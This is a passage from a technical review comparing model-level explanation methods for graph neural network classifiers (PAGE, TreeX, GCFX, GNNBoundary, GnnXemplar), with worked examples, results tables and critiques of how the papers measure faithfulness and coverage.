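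Repeating an ordinary search is simpler but can easily miss a pattern. If 90% of successful runs find one pattern and 10% find a second, ten successful runs have a 35% chance of all missing the second. That pattern may still account for most of the real graphs in the class, because the share of runs that find a pattern depends on how easily the search reaches it. Comparing the results with real graphs can reveal the gap. For example, if the explanations cover only 41% of the molecules in a class, researchers can look for missing patterns in the other 59%.

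## Prototypes, rules, counterfactuals and boundary graphs compared

A graph that maximises a class score doesn't show what most real members of the class have in common, how several patterns combine in a prediction, or how little has to change before the prediction flips. Other model-level methods address these questions directly, some without generating a graph.

### A shared piece of real graphs

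Shin, Kim and Shin (2022), in *PAGE*, look for patterns inside the training data. Their method takes a trained classifier and the training graphs that it assigns to a class. It returns a few prototype graphs, each cut out of a real graph:

1. Sort the graph embeddings of the class into clusters (two in the experiments), and take the three graphs nearest the centre of each cluster.
2. Score every way of picking one node from each of the three graphs, according to how well their node vectors match.
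3. Start with the best-scoring trio, then keep adding the best-scoring trio among its neighbours. This grows a matching subgraph in each of the three graphs.
4. Run the classifier on the three subgraphs and keep the one with the highest class probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from the next-best trios, for five starts in all, and keep the best result.

PAGE scores how well three nodes match by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Three copies of (2, 1) score 8 + 1 = 9, while two copies of (2, 1) and one (0, 3) score 0 + 3 = 3. The score is reliable only if no entries are negative, since three copies of (−2, −1) match perfectly but score −9.

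Clustering lets PAGE show more than one pattern per class. In BA-house, a synthetic dataset, graphs in one class contain either one house or two, and the labels do not record which. The classifier's embeddings still formed separate groups, and PAGE returned one prototype with a single house and another with two. This separation may depend on the classifier's sum pooling, because a second house changes the result of maximum pooling very little.

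Users have to choose the number of clusters. Shin and colleagues assume that users know how many patterns a class has, but on a new dataset they usually would not. Each prototype also depends on only three graphs, so a pattern that is common in the class but rare near the cluster centres can be left out.

Shin and colleagues compared PAGE with XGNN. On a dataset of 12,000 molecules classified by whether they contain a benzene ring, PAGE found the ring, while XGNN generated six carbon atoms but didn't close them into a ring. To test faithfulness, they corrupted between 0% and 50% of the training labels, trained a network on each version, and checked whether more accurate networks gave the explanation a higher class probability. The rank correlation between accuracy and class probability, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.73 for PAGE and −0.40 for XGNN on BA-house. On Mutagenicity, it was 0.44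 for PAGE and 0.25 for XGNN.

A house drawn by someone who knew the dataset would probably pass this test too, because more accurate networks are better at recognising houses. The result is therefore better evidence that PAGE describes the data well than that it would expose a shortcut. Using real graphs did not guarantee broader coverage either. In Saha and Bandyopadhyay's comparison, PAGE covered almost the same share of the mutagenic class as XGNN.

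A more direct test is to remove a prototype and see whether predictions change. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the prototypes with the largest weights in ProtGNN and PGIB, two networks that learn prototypes during training. They concluded that neither network's prototypes explain its classes faithfully. Although they were promoting a rival method, the same test would suit PAGE.

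### Rules that have to reproduce the logits

A logical rule can combine several patterns, and it can also require that a pattern be absent. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, use such rules in a method called TreeX. (They are a different group from the Lu and colleagues who introduced GNNAnatomy.) TreeX takes a trained classifier and its training graphs, and returns a list of weighted rules that together predict the classifier's logits:

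1. Group similar node vectors within each graph and cut out the neighbourhood around each group. Then cluster these pieces across the whole dataset. Each cluster is a "concept", and one typical piece illustrates it.
2. For each class, learn rules about which concepts are present or absent. A rule might read "a single ring or fused rings, and no chlorine".
3. Give each rule a vector that combines the vectors of its concepts, with the sign reversed for concepts that must be absent.
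4. For any graph, multiply the vectors of the rules it satisfies by learned weights, add them up, and pass the sum through the classifier's own final layers. Training adjusts the weights until the resulting logits are close to the original ones.

The rules replace the pooling step, while the message passing and the final layers stay the same. This lets us calculate what each rule contributes. Suppose the final layer is linear, with biases of −1 for "mutagenic" and 1 for "non-mutagenic". A molecule satisfies the ring rule, which adds 2 to the first logit and subtracts 1 from the second, and a nitro rule, which adds 1 to the first and subtracts 0.5 from the second. The logits are then 2 and −0.5, so the prediction is "mutagenic". Without the ring rule, they would be 0 and 0.5, and the prediction would be "non-mutagenic".

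Matching logits is a stricter test than matching predicted classes. For the density classifier, the rule "contains a cycle" gives the right label for every ring and tree in the training data. But a tree with n nodes has a logit of 1 − 40/n, which is −7 for five nodes and −1 for twenty. A rule based only on cycles would give both trees the same logit, and the error would show that the logit also depends on something else.

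The table shows how closely TreeX's predictions on test graphs matched those of the classifiers it explained. "Probability match" is 100% minus the average difference between the two sets of class probabilities. Lu and colleagues compare predicted classes on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Average logit error | Probability match | Same predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.26 | 97.2% | – |
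| BA-Neg | 0.90 | 92.3% | – |
| BAMultiShapes | 3.30 | 80.0% | 89.0% |
| Mutagenicity | 1.23 | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| NCI1 | 2.30 | 75.5% | 74.2% |

Lu and colleagues call these reconstructions faithful, which seems generous for the real molecules. On NCI1, the rules' predictions differ from the classifier's on about a quarter of the test set, while random guesses would differ on half. The strongest earlier rule-based method, LogicXGNN, does about as well on the molecules, with 81.4% on Mutagenicity and 73.8% on NCI1. However, Lu and colleagues took those figures from the LogicXGNN paper, so the two methods may have been explaining different networks.

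Some of the four classes in BA-Neg, a synthetic dataset, depend on a pattern being missing. When Lu and colleagues removed negative conditions from the rules, the probability match fell from 92.3% to 71.6%. A generated graph cannot express such a condition. If a class requires that there be no house, its explanation graph will have no house, but it will also lack many other patterns, so a reader cannot tell which absence matters.

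On Mutagenicity, removing negative conditions raised the logit error from 1.23 to 6.68 but left the probability match almost unchanged, at 80.2%. Errors in the two logits may have largely cancelled out in the probabilities.

To check that individual rules matter, Lu and colleagues removed the most important ones and found that TreeX's reconstructed logit for the predicted class fell while those for the other classes rose. This shows that the rules matter to the reconstruction, but not necessarily to the classifier, because a rule about one feature can reproduce the effect of another feature that usually accompanies it. To test the classifier itself, one would have to edit a graph until it no longer satisfied the rule, then run the original network on it.

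### Altered graphs that change class

A counterfactual is an altered version of an input that gets a different prediction. To explain the whole model, counterfactual methods look for a small set of such graphs that are close to as many real members of a class as possible. These graphs show how ordinary members of the class could change to get a different prediction, whereas a maximiser shows an extreme example of the class.

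*GCFX* first trains a generator. Two encoders read the same graph, one with the graph's label and the other with the opposite label. A decoder rebuilds the original graph from the first encoding and produces an altered graph from the second. Training favours altered graphs that stay close to the original but get the opposite prediction.

The trained generator then produces several altered graphs for every member of the class, and a greedy search chooses among them. Suppose candidate A is close to graphs 1, 2, 3 and 4, candidate B to graphs 3, 4 and 5, and candidate C to graphs 5 and 6. The search takes A first because it covers the most graphs. It then takes C, which adds two new graphs, while B would add only one. The search stops after 50 graphs for real datasets and 20 for synthetic ones.

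The table compares GCFX with GCFExplainer, an earlier method that searches by making random edits. Coverage is the share of the class's graphs within a set edit distance of at least one chosen graph. Cost is the average distance from each graph in the class to the nearest chosen graph, so lower is better. Edit distance measures the changes to nodes and edges needed to turn one graph into another. GCFX estimates it with a neural network because calculating it exactly is too slow.

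| Dataset | Coverage, GCFX | Coverage, GCFExplainer | Cost, GCFX | Cost, GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif (synthetic) | 41.3% | 33.2% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 59.8% | 53.3% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| AIDS | 31.9% | 27.3% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BBBP (entry of drugs into the brain) | 29.9% | 28.8% | 0.18 | 0.16 |

GCFX covers more graphs on every dataset, but on the molecular datasets its chosen graphs are further from the class on average. Even its best result leaves 40% of the class uncovered, and a reader would have to inspect 50 graphs to understand the other 60%. Much of the work that model-level explanation is supposed to save therefore remains.

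It is also unclear how many of the chosen graphs change class. *GCFX* measures this with a "validity" score, which as printed divides the probability of the original class by that of its strongest rival. A higher score would then mean failure, so the ratio is probably inverted. With the ratio reversed and capped at 1.5, the score of 1.15 on AIDS could mean that every graph barely changes class, with a probability of about 0.53 for the new class, or that 77% of the graphs reach the cap and the rest score zero.

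A single counterfactual can reveal a lot about a classifier's rule if the method allows the right edit. In the density classifier, adding one isolated node to a ring of fewer than 19 nodes changes the prediction from "cyclic" to "acyclic" even though the ring is intact, so the classifier cannot be detecting cycles. Deleting an edge from the ring also changes the prediction, but this is uninformative because a cycle detector would respond the same way. GCFX builds its altered graphs from the nodes of the original, so it would find only the edge deletion.

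Coverage figures from different papers are not comparable, because the papers measure closeness differently. Saha and Bandyopadhyay use distance between embeddings. In the density classifier, all rings have the same embedding, so one five-node ring covers every ring in the class. But the edit distance between that ring and a 35-node ring is at least 60. Embedding distance reflects what the classifier treats as similar, while edit distance probably reflects what a person would see as similar. Neither measure shows that the feature a reader notices in the explanation is the one that matters to the classifier.

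### Graphs that leave the classifier undecided

*GNNBoundary* (Wang and Shen, 2024) also generates graphs, but ones to which the classifier gives a probability of about one half for each of two classes. The method needs the classifier and some graphs from each class, which Wang and Shen take from the output of GNNInterpreter.

With more than two classes, some pairs of classes may not share a boundary. The method checks this by taking one graph from each class and moving in a straight line between their embeddings in the last hidden layer. The pair of graphs counts as a success if the classifier never predicts a third class on the line. Wang and Shen tried 10,000 pairs of graphs for each pair of classes and called two classes adjacent if more than 80% succeeded. By this test, 3 of 6 class pairs were adjacent in Motif, 2 of 3 in Collab (collaboration networks from three fields of physics) and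 6 of 15 in Enzymes. The check is indirect because points on the line may not be the embeddings of any graph.

GNNBoundary's search works like GNNInterpreter's, but its objective is designed to produce a graph with strong evidence for both classes. Suppose the classifier's current probabilities are 0.7 for House, 0.2 for House-X and 0.1 for a third class. The objective raises the House-X logit with a weight proportional to (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and lowers the third class's logit with a weight proportional to 0.1² = 0.01. It doesn't push the House logit in either direction, because House is already the leading class. Cross-entropy with a target probability of one half for both House and House-X would push the House logit down, because 0.7 is above the target, and this could remove evidence for House from the graph.

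A search succeeds when the probabilities of both classes are between 0.45 and 0.55. Across 1,000 runs of up to 500 iterations, GNNBoundary's success rate ranged from 57% to 100% for the 11 class pairs. Cross-entropy succeeded less often on ten pairs and equally often on one. The largest gap was for two classes of enzyme, where GNNBoundary succeeded in 75% of runs and cross-entropy in 25%.

Wang and Shen also generated 500 graphs for each pair and reported average probabilities close to 0.5 as evidence that the method is consistent, but the success criterion guarantees such averages. For House and House-X, the standard deviation was 0.028, about the same as for numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0.45 and 0.55.

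Some classifiers have no small boundary graphs. The density classifier gives no graph with 16 or fewer nodes a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, because a single edge changes the score too much. However, every tree with 34 to 50 nodes gets a probability in that range. Someone who saw a large tree on the border with "cyclic" would have reason to try an even larger one, and would find that the classifier gets it wrong. The complete graph, which maximises the score, provides no evidence of this error.

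Wang and Shen use the boundary graphs mainly to calculate three statistics. Margin is the smallest distance between a class's embeddings and those of the boundary graphs. Thickness is the distance from the boundary at which the classifier becomes confident. Complexity measures how many directions the boundary graphs' embeddings spread out in, from 0 for a single line to 1 for an even spread. In Collab, the high-energy physics class had a smaller margin towards astrophysics than towards condensed matter, and the classifier confused it with astrophysics more often.

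Two groups repeated this work in 2025. Bertrand, Bierling and colleagues (2025), in *[RE] GNNBoundary*, confirmed that the method reliably identifies adjacent classes and that, after intensive tuning only, it generates boundary graphs more effectively than cross-entropy does. Their values for the three statistics often differed widely from the published ones, and they concluded that the statistics are neither reliable nor precise.

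Chatupanyachotikul, Horns and Nastase (2025), in a separate paper with the same short title, found that the method works reliably in some settings but is very sensitive to the choice of settings. They also found that the generated graphs lack diversity and often represent only one region of the boundary.

That lack of diversity may explain why the original complexity values for Motif were below 0.0000003 for all three pairs. If the search keeps returning similar graphs, their embeddings will hardly spread out, however complicated the boundary is. Wang and Shen took the low values to mean that the classifier has simple boundaries.

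### Text rules for node classifiers

Some classifiers label the individual nodes of one large graph, such as the papers in a citation network, instead of whole graphs. A node's label may depend on hundreds of neighbours, each with hundreds of features, which is too much to show clearly in a picture. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore explains such classifiers in words.

GnnXemplar uses the classifier's node embeddings and predictions to list, for every node, the nearest nodes with the same predicted class. It then chooses representative nodes, called exemplars, with the kind of greedy search that GCFX uses. At each step it picks the node that appears in the most lists that don't yet contain an exemplar. The chosen set always covers at least 63% as many lists as the best possible set of the same size.

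A language model then writes a short program to separate the nodes that an exemplar represents from other nodes. It receives each node's features and a summary of its neighbourhood. The method runs the program, shows the language model the nodes that were misclassified, and requests a better version until the program is accurate enough or the method reaches a limit. Finally, the language model translates the program into English. A node belongs to a class if it satisfies the rule of any of that class's exemplars.

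On eight datasets, the rules matched between 78% and 93% of the classifier's predictions. GNNInterpreter's explanations matched about 50% on the three datasets where Armgaan and colleagues could apply the method. They counted a node as a match only if its neighbourhood contained GNNInterpreter's explanation graph exactly, which is a harsh test for a method not meant to produce rules.

One rule exposed an error in the classifier. In a dataset of users of a question-and-answer website, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described the opposite. The rule accurately described the classifier, which had also labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive. As with the false House-X motifs, the explanation was useful because it didn't match the data.

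Armgaan and colleagues also asked 60 people five questions each. For each question, participants saw the same explanation as text and as a picture of a subgraph, and chose the form they preferred. They preferred text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 participants chose it more often than the picture. For one question, the researchers deliberately used a small, simple subgraph to check that people were not choosing text out of habit. On that question, 36 people preferred text and 24 preferred the picture, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

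The study measured participants' preferences, not their understanding. Participants didn't have to predict what the classifier would do with a new node, so the text may have been easier to read without being more informative. The results are also weak evidence about molecules, where a chemist may find a drawing of a ring with a nitro group clearer than a sentence describing it.

### The methods side by side

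The table compares these methods with the two main ways of generating high-scoring graphs. "Coverage" refers to what each method's own paper measures.

| Method | Question answered | Real or generated graphs | Coverage measured? | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN, GNNInterpreter | Which graph scores highest for this class? | Generated | No | The graph may be unlike most real members of the class |
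| PAGE | What do typical members of this class share? | Pieces of real graphs | No | It cannot show a pattern that is missing from the training data |
| TreeX | Which combinations of patterns reproduce the logits? | Rules, illustrated by pieces of real graphs | No, but it measures agreement on test graphs | The rules may rely on features that merely accompany the ones the classifier uses |
| GCFX | Which graphs close to this class get a different prediction? | Generated | Yes, by edit distance | Fifty graphs still leave much of the class uncovered |
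| GNNBoundary | Which graphs leave the classifier undecided between two classes? | Generated | No | It needs intensive tuning and may show only one part of the boundary |
| GnnXemplar | Which typical nodes and written rules account for this class? | Real nodes, described in text | Yes, by nearest neighbours in the embedding space | It explains node classifiers only, and its user study did not test understanding |
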